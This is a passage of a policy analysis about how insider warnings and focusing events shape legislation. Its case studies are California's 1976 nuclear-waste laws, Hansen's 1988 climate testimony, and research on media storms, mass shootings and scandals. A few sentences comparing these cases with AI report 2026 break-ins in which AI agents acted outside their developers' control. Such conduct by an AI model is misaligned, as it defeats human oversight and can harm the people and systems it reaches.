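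Governor Edmund Brown took no position on Proposition 15, but he credited it with the success of the three bills, which he called "the toughest ever passed", according to The Michigan Daily's *Cal. nixes nuclear control* (1976). The Assembly committee that drafted the bills presented them as moderate alternatives to the initiative. Tarlock's *California Need Not Go Nuclear* (1983) describes them as an attempt to blunt the initiative's popular appeal.

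None of these accounts credits the engineers. The engineers and the publicity around their resignations helped a campaign that frightened the legislature, but the campaign had put its measure on the ballot before they joined.

Legislators also had a legal reason not to mention the engineers. Federal law reserved reactor safety for the NRC, and a state law that openly regulated safety would probably have failed in court. Environmental Law Reporter reported in 1976 that the new laws did not mention reactor safety. Citing Minor's letter as a reason for a bill would have given the utilities an argument against the bill. The lack of credit to the engineers is therefore weaker evidence against their influence than it would be in another field.

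The choice of waste also suited public opinion. In a survey of more than 1,000 Californian adults, Hensler and Hensler (1979), in *Evaluating nuclear power*, found that people's views on nuclear power were most closely tied to whether they thought radioactive waste would harm future generations. Most knew very little about nuclear plants, and what they knew had almost no bearing on whether they approved of them. The engineers were experts on control rooms and containment, which were harder to legislate on and mattered less to voters.

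### Fifty years without a new reactor

The ban soon affected the proposed Sundesert plant. In 1978 a legislative committee voted nine to four against exempting it, as *California may drop nuclear-power plans* reported at the time.

PG&E and another utility sued, arguing that federal law overrode the state's. The trial court agreed with them, but the appeals court did not, and on April 20, 1983, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the ban on new plants. In *PG & E v. State Energy Comm'n* (1983), the Court reasoned that the federal government controls the safety of nuclear power, while states decide economic questions such as whether they need a plant and what kind to build. The Court accepted California's explanation that its purpose was economic, because nobody can know what a reactor will cost before knowing what will happen to its waste.

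Tarlock thought the result was right but the reasoning was a fiction, since nobody can really separate the cost of nuclear waste from its danger. He also pointed out that other states' laws might fail if legislators had drafted them less carefully. The ruling is awkward for insiders because the law survived by leaving out the argument that the engineers had given up their jobs to make.

The condition remains unmet. Neither the state's energy commission nor the NRC has ever found that a proven disposal technology exists (California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, 2026). Federal law required the government to start taking spent fuel from power plants by 1998, but the planned repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada ran into technical and legal trouble. PG&E's Diablo Canyon plant, which the 1976 laws exempted, opened in the mid-1980s and is now the only one running in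 the state.

Lawmakers have tried to get around the ban about half a dozen times in the last twenty years, according to Christie (2026), in *Happy Birthday, Nuclear Safeguards Act*, an article for the Sierra Club, which supports the ban. Two attempts came in 2026. In April, an Assembly committee killed a bill that would have allowed small reactors. Lisa Calderon's bill, AB 2647, would have exempted designs that the NRC had licensed since 2005, but she removed the exemption to get the bill through committee. The Assembly passed the final version 71 to 1, and Governor Newsom signed it on September 30. It orders a study, due by January 2028, that must recommend changes to the 1976 laws, according to GovBuddy's *AB 2647* (2026).

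The law is still in force, but Penn (2026), in *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power*, reports that the state's lawmakers now care much less about spent fuel, the worry that led to it, than about clean electricity. Five other states lifted their restrictions over the past decade, and eleven still have some, according to Insurance Journal's *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban* (2026).

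The law's effect on reactor construction is less certain. Christie says PG&E once hoped for ten plants along the coast. But utilities across the country stopped ordering reactors at the end of the 1970s, even in states without a ban. Ralph Cavanagh, who helped negotiate an earlier plan to close Diablo Canyon, told Insurance Journal that no Californian power company has had "the slightest interest" in building more reactors. After Sundesert, the ban may have lasted partly because few companies badly wanted it repealed.

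### What Hansen told the Senate

Hansen directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, which kept one of the main records of global temperature. On June 23, 1988, he told the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources that the earth was warmer than at any time since measurements began. He said the warming was large enough to attribute to the greenhouse effect with high confidence, and that his computer simulations indicated the effect was already large enough to start changing the odds of summer heat waves.

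Hansen's best-known figure, 99 percent, came from a short calculation. From 1950 to 1980, annual global temperatures typically differed from the thirty-year mean by about 0.13°C (the standard deviation). The first five months of 1988 were almost 0.4°C above that mean, or about three standard deviations. Hansen put the probability of a departure that large occurring by chance at about 1 percent. The 99 percent therefore applied to whether the warming was real, not to its cause. Many news reports conflated the two.

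Hansen was less cautious with reporters afterwards. He told them it was time to "stop waffling so much" and say that the evidence was strong. The *New York Times* put the story on its front page the next day.

Hansen was a government scientist whom a committee had invited to describe his institute's work. He leaked nothing and accused nobody of hiding anything, and other researchers could examine his temperature record and his model. His testimony was new because a scientist of his standing was willing to say in public that the warming had arrived, which many of his colleagues were not. In June 1989 the journal *Science* described their discomfort under the headline "Hansen vs. the World on the Greenhouse Threat". Most of them objected to his confidence about the cause of the warming, not to the idea that the gases would warm the planet.

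Hansen's 1988 testimony still counts as an insider disclosure, but it lacked the evidence of concealment that made Merrill Williams's tobacco papers and Haugen's files valuable. Hansen came closer to that in May 1989, when he told a Senate subcommittee under Al Gore that the White House budget office had changed his written testimony to make his conclusions sound less certain. That disclosure also made the front page.

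### A hearing in a heat wave

Hansen had told the same committee much the same in November 1987, and hardly anybody noticed. Timothy Wirth, the Colorado senator who arranged the 1988 hearing, later said that his staff had called the weather service to ask which day was usually the hottest in Washington. The temperature on the day of the hearing reached 98°F. Wirth also used to say that his staff had opened the windows the night before so that the air conditioning would fail, but in 2015 he told the *Washington Post* that this had not happened.

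The hearing was a discretionary window in Howlett's scheme, since Senator Wirth chose its timing. A month later he introduced legislation to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20 percent, which did not pass. Like Waxman with the tobacco papers, Wirth was a policy entrepreneur who knew how he wanted to use Hansen's testimony.

Other events that summer were beyond any senator's control. A drought had ruined crops across the Midwest and stranded barges on the Mississippi, and fires later burned much of Yellowstone National Park. A long-planned conference on the atmosphere opened in Toronto four days after the hearing and called for a 20 percent cut in emissions by 2005. It was also an election year, and in August George H. W. Bush promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect".

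The sociologist Sheldon Ungar examined the episode in "The Rise and (Relative) Decline of Global Warming as a Social Problem" (1992). He argued that scientists had warned about greenhouse gases for years without making them a public issue. The summer of 1988 made them one by causing what he called a social scare, in which people felt a threat in their daily lives and wanted to know what was causing it. Public attention then fell when the weather returned to normal and other subjects competed for it.

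The November 1987 hearing supports Ungar, because the witness, the committee and the argument were nearly the same as in 1988 and only the weather was very different. But heat alone wasn't enough. The American heat wave of 1980 killed more than a thousand people and started no comparable alarm about the climate. In 1988 people had both the heat and an explanation for it from a NASA scientist. The public blamed the heat on the greenhouse effect even though Hansen had told the senators that nobody could do so for a particular heat wave. Later research traced the drought mainly to ocean temperatures in the Pacific.

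In a 1999 study of warming coverage in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from 1980 to 1995, Katherine McComas and James Shanahan found a cycle much like the one Downs had described. Stories about the dangers of warming dominated while coverage was rising. Disputes among scientists became more prominent once it had levelled off, and the cost of acting drew more attention then and during the decline. In a 1996 study of five American newspapers, Craig Trumbo found a similar peak around 1989 and 1990, with politicians and interest groups gradually replacing scientists as quoted sources.

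The argument over the causes of warming also went badly for the scientists. Companies and trade associations formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to oppose limits on emissions. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff sampled stories from four leading newspapers from 1988 to 2002 and found that 53 percent gave roughly equal weight to human and natural causes, long after most climate scientists had stopped doing so.

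Interest in climate change later peaked at higher levels than in 1988. Researchers at the University of Colorado, whose newspaper counts start in the early 2000s, recorded surges around 2007, at the Copenhagen climate summit in December 2009 and, higher still, at the Glasgow summit in late 2021. The last two were scheduled policy windows. Scheduled negotiations later did much to draw attention to the issue, as the weather had in the summer of 1988.

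### What the alarm left behind

Several institutions date from the years when attention was high:

- **1988.** Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the research.
- **1990.** Congress passed the Global Change Research Act, which gave a federal research programme a permanent legal basis and required a national assessment at least every four years.
- **1992.** Countries agreed the United Nations climate treaty in New York and signed it in Rio de Janeiro, and the Senate approved it that October.

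Hansen can take only part of the credit for the policy response that followed his 1988 testimony. The World Meteorological Organization had begun planning for the IPCC in 1987, and in December of that year Congress ordered the government to prepare a national climate policy. His testimony came after this process had begun, just as the Three Mile Island accident came after nuclear power had begun to decline.

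The treaty asked rich countries to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels, but did not oblige them to. In 1997, before negotiators agreed on binding targets in Kyoto, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any deal that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. No president submitted the Kyoto agreement for approval. In 2009 the House passed a national cap on emissions by 219 votes to 212, but the Senate never voted on it. The Environmental Protection Agency regulated car emissions under the much older Clean Air Act, but in February 2026 the Trump administration revoked the finding those rules were based on.

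Even the research institutions have proved vulnerable. In April 2025 the administration dismissed the roughly 400 people writing the next national assessment, and in January 2026 it announced that the United States would leave both the IPCC and the treaty. Both still operate without the United States, so they remain lasting outputs by the strict test, though they are no longer American in the same sense.

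### Why the smaller demand lasted

The Californian law stays in force without anyone's continuing interest. It has no budget or staff to cut, and repealing it takes a majority, while its supporters can block a repeal in one committee. It ends when the federal government solves a problem that it has failed to solve for fifty years. The climate programmes depend on yearly funding, and the treaty depends on governments agreeing to new promises, so both needed repeated attention that they didn't always get.

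Cost matters at least as much as design. The 1976 laws exempted every plant that was running or well under construction, so no worker lost a job and no electricity bill rose that summer. Voters rejected Proposition 15, which threatened both jobs and bills. A limit on carbon dioxide would have raised prices for nearly everybody within a few years, and Downs expected enthusiasm to fail at that point.

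The engineers had an easier problem than Hansen, so their success does not show that he should have asked for something narrower. A state can refuse permission for a handful of reactors and buy electricity from elsewhere, but nobody can stop global warming by declining to build one kind of plant in one state. The engineers' success was also partial, since the law addressed only waste, one of Minor's three complaints, and left the reactors he had helped to design running.

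### How the two cases differ from AI

In 1976 the harm from reactors was mostly invisible. The Browns Ferry fire injured nobody outside the plant, and the Three Mile Island accident was still three years away. But spent fuel was piling up in pools at every site, and both sides admitted that it had nowhere to go, so legislators could write a condition that an official could check. AI companies have no equivalent of the fuel pools, and the nearest thing is the series of break-ins by AI agents in 2026. The loss of control that Jacob Coxon warned about has not produced anything a legislator can inspect.

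In 1988, Hansen needed both the drought, which people could see but which was poor evidence of climate change, and the temperature record, which was good evidence that nobody could see. AI insiders have been in a similar position since the Hugging Face hack, with a real incident and a much larger claim about where it leads. The incident and the claim are arguably more closely connected than in Hansen's case, because the agents in the hack did act outside their developers' control, whereas the drought was caused mainly by conditions in the Pacific.

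AI compares worst with the two earlier cases on evidence. Hansen's 1 percent came from a published record and a calculation that critics could repeat, and other groups did so within a few years. The NRC had a long official study of reactor accidents, which its critics could attack in detail. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic offered no such calculation for his estimate of the risk from AI, and there is no agreed way to make one. Much of what might inform such an estimate, including the results of internal tests and records of how agents behave, belongs to the companies. AI insiders can therefore publish measurements that outsiders have no other way to get, which Hansen could not do, but few have done so far.

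## What studies of many events have measured

Case histories tend to cover memorable successes. To avoid this bias, political scientists and economists have studied many events at once, including those that led nowhere, and compared what legislatures did afterwards with what they usually do. None of them has done this for insider disclosures. The most closely related studies cover disasters, surges of news coverage, mass shootings and corporate scandals.

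### Hearings after disasters and news surges

For *After Disaster*, Birkland studied testimony to Congress about earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He expected the attention an event received to depend on its news coverage, its damage and deaths, how many people it affected, how many groups discussed it, and what those groups thought of existing policy. Birkland (2005) reported in a lecture on this work, *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, that this model fitted earthquakes better than hurricanes.

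The topics that witnesses chose suggest why. At earthquake hearings, witnesses who mentioned a particular earthquake talked mainly about disaster relief, while those who mentioned none talked mainly about the national programme for reducing earthquake hazards. At hurricane hearings, both groups talked mainly about relief. Witnesses responding to a recent disaster focused on helping the victims, and discussion of prevention depended on people who stayed interested between disasters. Earthquakes had a large community of seismologists and engineers, who won a national programme in 1977. Hurricanes had few such experts, and the equivalent programme began only in 2004. AI safety has a community of researchers with proposals ready, so an AI incident may be more like an earthquake than a hurricane in this respect.

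Birkland had fewer large oil spills and nuclear accidents to compare. Among American reactor accidents, only Three Mile Island drew wide and lasting attention, so any general conclusion about nuclear accidents rests mostly on that one.

*The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention* (Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues, 2017) compared 31,034 front-page stories from the *New York Times* with 15,435 congressional hearings, all from 1996 to 2006. For each of 16 domestic topics, it calculated the topic's monthly share of the front page and of hearings. When a topic's average share of the front page over three months was one percentage point higher, its share of hearings the next month was about 0.44 points higher.

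They also tested whether coverage has a larger effect during a "media storm". They defined a storm as a jump in coverage of at least 150 percent in a week that takes a subject to at least 20 percent of the front page and lasts a week or longer. They counted 61 storms over events in the United States, or about one every two months. Without a storm, an extra point of coverage was associated with 0.26 extra points of hearings. Each month with a storm in the previous quarter added another 0.13, so the effect of extra coverage was about 50 percent larger after one such month.

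These effects are real but small for any one disclosure. If a topic's share of the front page rose from its average of 3.16 percent to 20 percent for one week and then fell back, its average for the quarter would rise by about 1.3 percentage points. That increase predicts a rise of about 0.57 points in the topic's share of congressional hearings. Congress held roughly 117 hearings a month in those years, so the week of headlines would lead to about two extra hearings over the following three months.

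In the same model, each storm month also lowers the predicted share of hearings by 2.4 points, before counting the effect of the steeper slope. The two effects cancel out when a topic averages about 18 percent of the front page over three months, roughly four standard deviations above normal. Only subjects on the scale of a national emergency stay that prominent for a quarter. Below 18 percent, the model does not predict that a storm will produce more hearings than the same amount of ordinary coverage.

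Walgrave and colleagues do not claim that press coverage independently caused the hearings, since both may respond to the same events. They also found a weaker influence of hearings on coverage. The share of people who named a topic as the country's most important problem had no detectable effect on the next month's hearings. Their model explains only about 5 percent of the month-to-month variation within a topic, so a committee's other reasons for holding a hearing evidently matter much more than front-page coverage.

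Media storms are hard to predict. UC Davis' *What is a media storm* describes research by Amber Boydstun, one of the 2017 study's researchers, that began with the killing of George Floyd in 2020. American police kill many unarmed Black men every year, and almost none of the deaths get nearly as much coverage. Boydstun saw nothing in the facts of Floyd's case that set it apart. Coverage of resignations from AI companies is probably also hard to predict, since Jacob Coxon's made headlines for weeks and many others with comparable complaints did not.

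### Bills introduced and laws passed

One legislator can introduce a bill, but a law normally needs majorities in two chambers and the signature of a governor or president. An event can therefore have a clear effect on bills and a different effect, or none, on laws.

The best evidence of this comes from *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2020), which compared American states that had a mass shooting with states that did not, from 1989 to 2014. The data include more than 20,000 firearm bills, about 3,200 of which became law. A mass shooting increased the number of firearm bills introduced in that state the following year by 15 percent. Mass shootings account for well under 1 percent of gun deaths, but each death in one led to dozens of times as many bills as an ordinary gun homicide. This strongly supports Birkland's view that harm draws more attention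 when it falls in one place at one time.

The 15 percent increase is modest in absolute terms. The average state introduced about 16 firearm bills a year, so a shooting added a little over two. If the added bills had passed at the usual rate of about 16 percent, states would have gained about one extra law for every three shootings.

The effect on enacted laws depended on which party controlled the legislature. In states with Republican legislatures, the number of new laws that loosened gun restrictions rose by at least 75 percent in the year after a mass shooting. In states with Democratic legislatures, Luca and colleagues found no significant effect on the laws passed. A count of bills alone would have shown that shootings lead to more legislation, but not that the new laws loosened restrictions. Kingdon's account predicts that an event's effect will depend on who is in power. Insiders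 face a similar risk, because a disclosure about dangerous AI can help the supporters of a weak federal law that overrides stronger state laws.

*Corporate Scandals and Regulation*, by Hail, Tahoun and Wang (2018), counted only rules that had taken effect. They searched newspapers and legal records in 26 countries, from as early as 1800, and identified 2,244 corporate scandals and 1,081 new regulations. Most were about accounting, fraud or investor protection. They then tested whether scandals in the previous three years made a new regulation more likely, controlling for economic growth, inflation and the usual differences between countries.

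Scandals made regulation more likely, but not by much. A country with at least one scandal in each of the past three years was about 6 percentage points more likely to pass a regulation than a country with none. Countries passed a new regulation in 21 percent of all the years in the sample. The effect of recent regulation was about twice as large as that of scandals, at 13 points.

More surprisingly, the relationship also ran the other way, and countries that had recently regulated were 12 percentage points more likely to have a scandal. Perhaps the rules failed, or firms moved their misconduct elsewhere. Hail and colleagues also suggest that new rules let regulators recognise misconduct that people had previously tolerated. The United States banned the bribery of foreign officials in 1977, after bribery cases at the aircraft maker Lockheed and other companies. Its securities regulator brought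 eight cases under the ban in the first ten years and more than fifty within twenty years. Something similar may happen with AI, so a rise in the incidents that developers report under California's SB 53 would not by itself show that the law had failed.

The link from scandals to regulation was also limited to certain places and periods. It was significant in 14 of the 26 countries when each was tested separately, stronger in emerging markets than in rich ones, and absent in countries with a French legal tradition. It appeared after the Second World War but disappeared after 1970. Hail and colleagues suggest that scandals may have become too common by then to compare years with and without them. After 1970, Britain had only six years without a scandal and Japan only eight. They also suggest that regulators may have become quicker to react, responding in less than a year.

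A third explanation is that people had already made up their minds. A Prospect review of a book on corporate scandals by the political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee describes their 2023 survey of 36,000 people in Britain, France, Germany and the United States. Americans held ordinary opinions on climate change but were unusually certain that they understood the issue well enough to have an opinion. According to the review, scandals no longer provoke change where opinion has hardened this much, and the 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX was another missed chance. Opinion on AI may have been less hardened in 2026, because most voters saw little difference between the parties on it, but the election campaign was already giving them reasons to choose sides.

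### How long the effects last

The measured durations differ mostly because the studies follow different things. A single post lasts hours, a news story lasts weeks and a whole topic can rise and fall over years.

- **Social media posts.** Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*, found that a popular hashtag stayed among Twitter's top 50 for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016.
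- **Hearings.** Walgrave and colleagues looked for effects of coverage within three months. Extra hearings barely sustained themselves, because a rise of ten points in a topic's share in one month predicted a rise of only about half a point in the next.
- **Bills.** Luca and colleagues measured the increase over one year.
- **Regulations.** Hail and colleagues found much the same effect when they left a gap of one or two further years between the scandals and the rule.
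- **Whole topics.** Tests of Downs's cycle give the longest durations. Howlett's Canadian issues rose and fell over several months to two and a half years, and coverage of global warming took several years to climb to its peak around 1990 and fall back.

Birkland also listed the laws and programmes that followed particular earthquakes. Thirteen of the Californian ones are dated and linked to a single earthquake. Four came in the same calendar year, five a year later, two after two years, one after three and one after four. The typical delay was about a year, and eleven of the thirteen fell within Birkland's usual two-year period. The list includes only earthquakes that led to a law or programme, so it can show how long these took but not how often earthquakes produce them. Delays were longer outside California. Florida created its hurricane loss programme seven years after Hurricane Andrew,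 and the federal earthquake programme came thirteen years after the Alaskan earthquake of 1964.

DeLeo and colleagues say that the window for policy change normally closes when the public and the press stop focusing on the event. A calculation can illustrate how demanding this limit is, but it has to assume how fast coverage declines because none of these studies reports a rate.

Suppose a disclosure lifts its topic from 3.16 percent of the front page to 20 percent, and that the excess then halves every two weeks. At the peak the excess is 16.84 points. A quantity that keeps halving never reaches zero, so coverage can count as back to normal when it is within a tenth of its earlier level, which means an excess of 0.316 points. The time *t* in weeks then satisfies:

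16.84 × (1/2)^(*t*/2) = 0.316

For coverage to return to normal, the excess has to shrink by a factor of about 53, or 5.7 halvings. That takes a little over 11 weeks if the excess halves every two weeks, under six weeks if it halves every week, and 23 weeks if it halves every four. After the Supreme Court's tobacco ruling in 2000, press coverage took several months to return to its earlier level, which fits the slower end of that range better.

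Laws take much longer. The table gives the time from the event to the law, and how slowly coverage would have had to fade from the same peak to still be 10% above normal when the law was signed.

| Event | Law that followed | Weeks between them | Halving time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exxon Valdez spill, March 1989 | Oil Pollution Act, August 1990 | 73 | 13 weeks |
| Vioxx withdrawal, September 2004 | FDA Amendments Act, September 2007 | 156 | 27 weeks |
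| Edward Snowden's leak of surveillance documents, June 2013 | USA Freedom Act, June 2015 | 104 | 18 weeks |
| Jan Leike's posts and the OpenAI exit contract, May 2024 | California's SB 53, September 2025 | 71 | 12 weeks |

Coverage would have to fade three to seven times more slowly than in the four-week case, which is already a generous assumption. Real coverage does not fall smoothly, since a trial or a hearing can produce a second peak. Even so, a legislator can usually outlast the headlines by a year or more. Something else has to keep the subject on the agenda until the vote, and in two of the four cases it was partly an expiry date. The FDA's fees were about to expire in 2007, and the surveillance power at the centre of Snowden's leak had lapsed the day before Congress passed its replacement.

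The leak by Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency contractor, is one of the few insider disclosures whose effect on the public researchers have measured in detail. *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (Preibusch, 2015) used records of what people searched for and visited online, and found that their behaviour hardly changed, although the press kept covering the story.

### Whether the messenger matters

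Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and Daniel Schiff ran the one large experiment on how to interest legislators in AI policy, reported in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed the offices of more than 7,300 of the country's just under 7,400 state legislators. Some offices received a story, some received expert information, and others received only background on the organisation. The email offered a fact sheet or story and a webinar. The Schiffs counted an office as engaged if somebody clicked on the material, clicked to register for the webinar or attended it.

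The stories covered topics such as competition with China and the arrest of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly detained because of a facial recognition error. According to The Living Library, offices that received a story were 30 percent more likely to engage than those that received only the background. Expert information was about as effective. LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) adds that appeals to ethical harm engaged legislators as much as appeals to economic competition, regardless of party.

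This is good evidence that a technical subject does not require a technical approach. An insider can usually offer both a story and expertise, but the experiment did not estimate the effect of combining them. It measured clicks, which take a legislator's assistant a few seconds and come even earlier in the process than introducing a bill. The gun study shows that a rise in bills is itself weak evidence of a change in laws.

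Above all, the Schiffs varied the message but sent every email from the same organisation, so their results cannot show whether a letter from Coxon would have done better than one from a think tank.

No survey experiment appears to have varied who delivers a warning about AI. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) came closest. Its three experiments, with 10,800 people, varied whether news headlines described AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of present harm or a benefit. Headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms, which still worried readers more. This weakens a common objection to warnings like Coxon's, that talk of extinction crowds out other problems, but the experiments did not test whether the source of a warning matters.

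Experiments on other subjects give some idea of how persuasive insiders might be. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) had people read arguments about the powers of the courts, attributed to either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor, or more so, when he argued for stronger ones. Benegal and Scruggs (2018) similarly found that corrections of misinformation about climate change worked best when they came from Republicans, whose party had the least to gain from them.

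People seem to give extra weight to someone who speaks against their own interest. Criticism of a company would then carry more weight when it comes from employees who still hold shares or a job there, which fits the view that Evan Hubinger's agreement with Coxon mattered more than the resignation. But the effect depends on what the audience thinks the speaker's interest is. A legislator who accepted David Sacks's argument about the companies' motives would hear a current employee's warning as lobbying and give it no extra weight.

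### Narrative numbing

Warnings may also lose their force when there are too many of them. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* (2026) looked for a similar effect with hurricanes. It used Google Trends, an index of how often people search for a term, to track public interest in 18 storms for a year each: six from before the COVID-19 pandemic, six from during it and six from after. Interest was significantly lower during the pandemic and stayed lower afterwards. The paper argues that a flood of information and misinformation, together with political polarisation, had weakened both focusing events and the stories that advocates tell about them.

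The study did not test whether people stop listening to a warning after hearing it repeatedly, which is what the name suggests. It compared three periods rather than people who had received the same warning several times, and several things besides public patience changed between those periods. Hurricanes differ in strength and in whom they hit, and six per period is too few to average out those differences. Google's index also measures a search term's share of all searches, not the number of people who care. By the latest period, some people may have been asking an AI chatbot about a hurricane instead of searching for it. The result suggests that public attention to disasters has declined, but the idea that repeated warnings caused the decline is still a hypothesis.

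Mrinank Sharma's AI warning drew fewer views than Leike's, but Coxon's posts seven months later drew far more than either. If repetition simply numbed the audience, views would have kept falling. The pattern is more consistent with an audience that ignores a familiar warning until something new, such as the Hugging Face hack, makes it believable. However, this comparison covers only three cases, which also differed in author, platform algorithms and political circumstances.

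Scandals might provide better evidence for numbing. Hail and colleagues recorded an average of about 4 scandals a year before 1970 and 33 a year afterwards, and the later scandals no longer predicted regulation. But they had to treat a year with one scandal the same as a year with twenty, so their method has less statistical power when scandals are frequent. A study that counted the regulations following each scandal separately could test whether the tenth scandal had less effect than the first.

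### What applies to insiders

Two of these studies probably contain some insider disclosures, but neither separates them from other events.

| Study | What counted as an event | Insider disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Birkland | Earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents | None |
| Walgrave and colleagues | Any subject with enough front-page coverage | Possibly some, mixed with other news |
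| Luca and colleagues | Mass shootings | None |
| Hail and colleagues | Corporate scandals in the press, however they came to light | Some, mixed with other scandals |
| The Schiffs | Emails from an AI think tank | None |
| *Narrative Numbing* | Hurricanes | None |

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies and found that employees had brought about 17 percent of them to light, more than the securities regulator or the auditors had. If that share held for the whole of Hail and colleagues' sample, it would include several hundred cases that employees exposed. Nobody seems to have separated those cases and tested whether regulation followed them more often than other scandals. Hail and colleagues do mention that outsiders who had worked out that Bernard Madoff's investment fund was a fraud repeatedly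 told the press and the regulator, but neither took a serious interest until the fund collapsed in 2008.

Of these findings, the relation between coverage and hearings applies best to insider disclosures, because Walgrave and colleagues measured it for news of every kind. A committee that reads about AI on the front page for a week has similar reasons to respond whether the news began with an accident or a resignation. The gap between bills and laws should also apply, since it comes from the way legislatures work. So should the long delay before a law passes, and insiders find it as hard as anyone else to keep attention on a subject for a year or more.

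The effect sizes do not carry over to disclosures. The 15 percent increase in firearm bills followed shootings that killed several people, whereas a disclosure usually reveals only that something bad could happen, so 15 percent is more likely an upper limit than an estimate of a disclosure's effect. The method would also have to change. Luca and colleagues could compare states because nobody times a shooting to suit the legislature, but insiders can choose when to disclose. A fair test would separate disclosures that reporters obtained without warning from those that insiders scheduled.

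A study of insider disclosures would also need a list of forgotten ones. Whistleblower offices are the obvious source because they record complaints even when nothing comes of them. But the yearly summaries due under SB 53 will be anonymous and aggregated, which protects the people who wrote the reports but makes it hard to match any report to a hearing or a bill.
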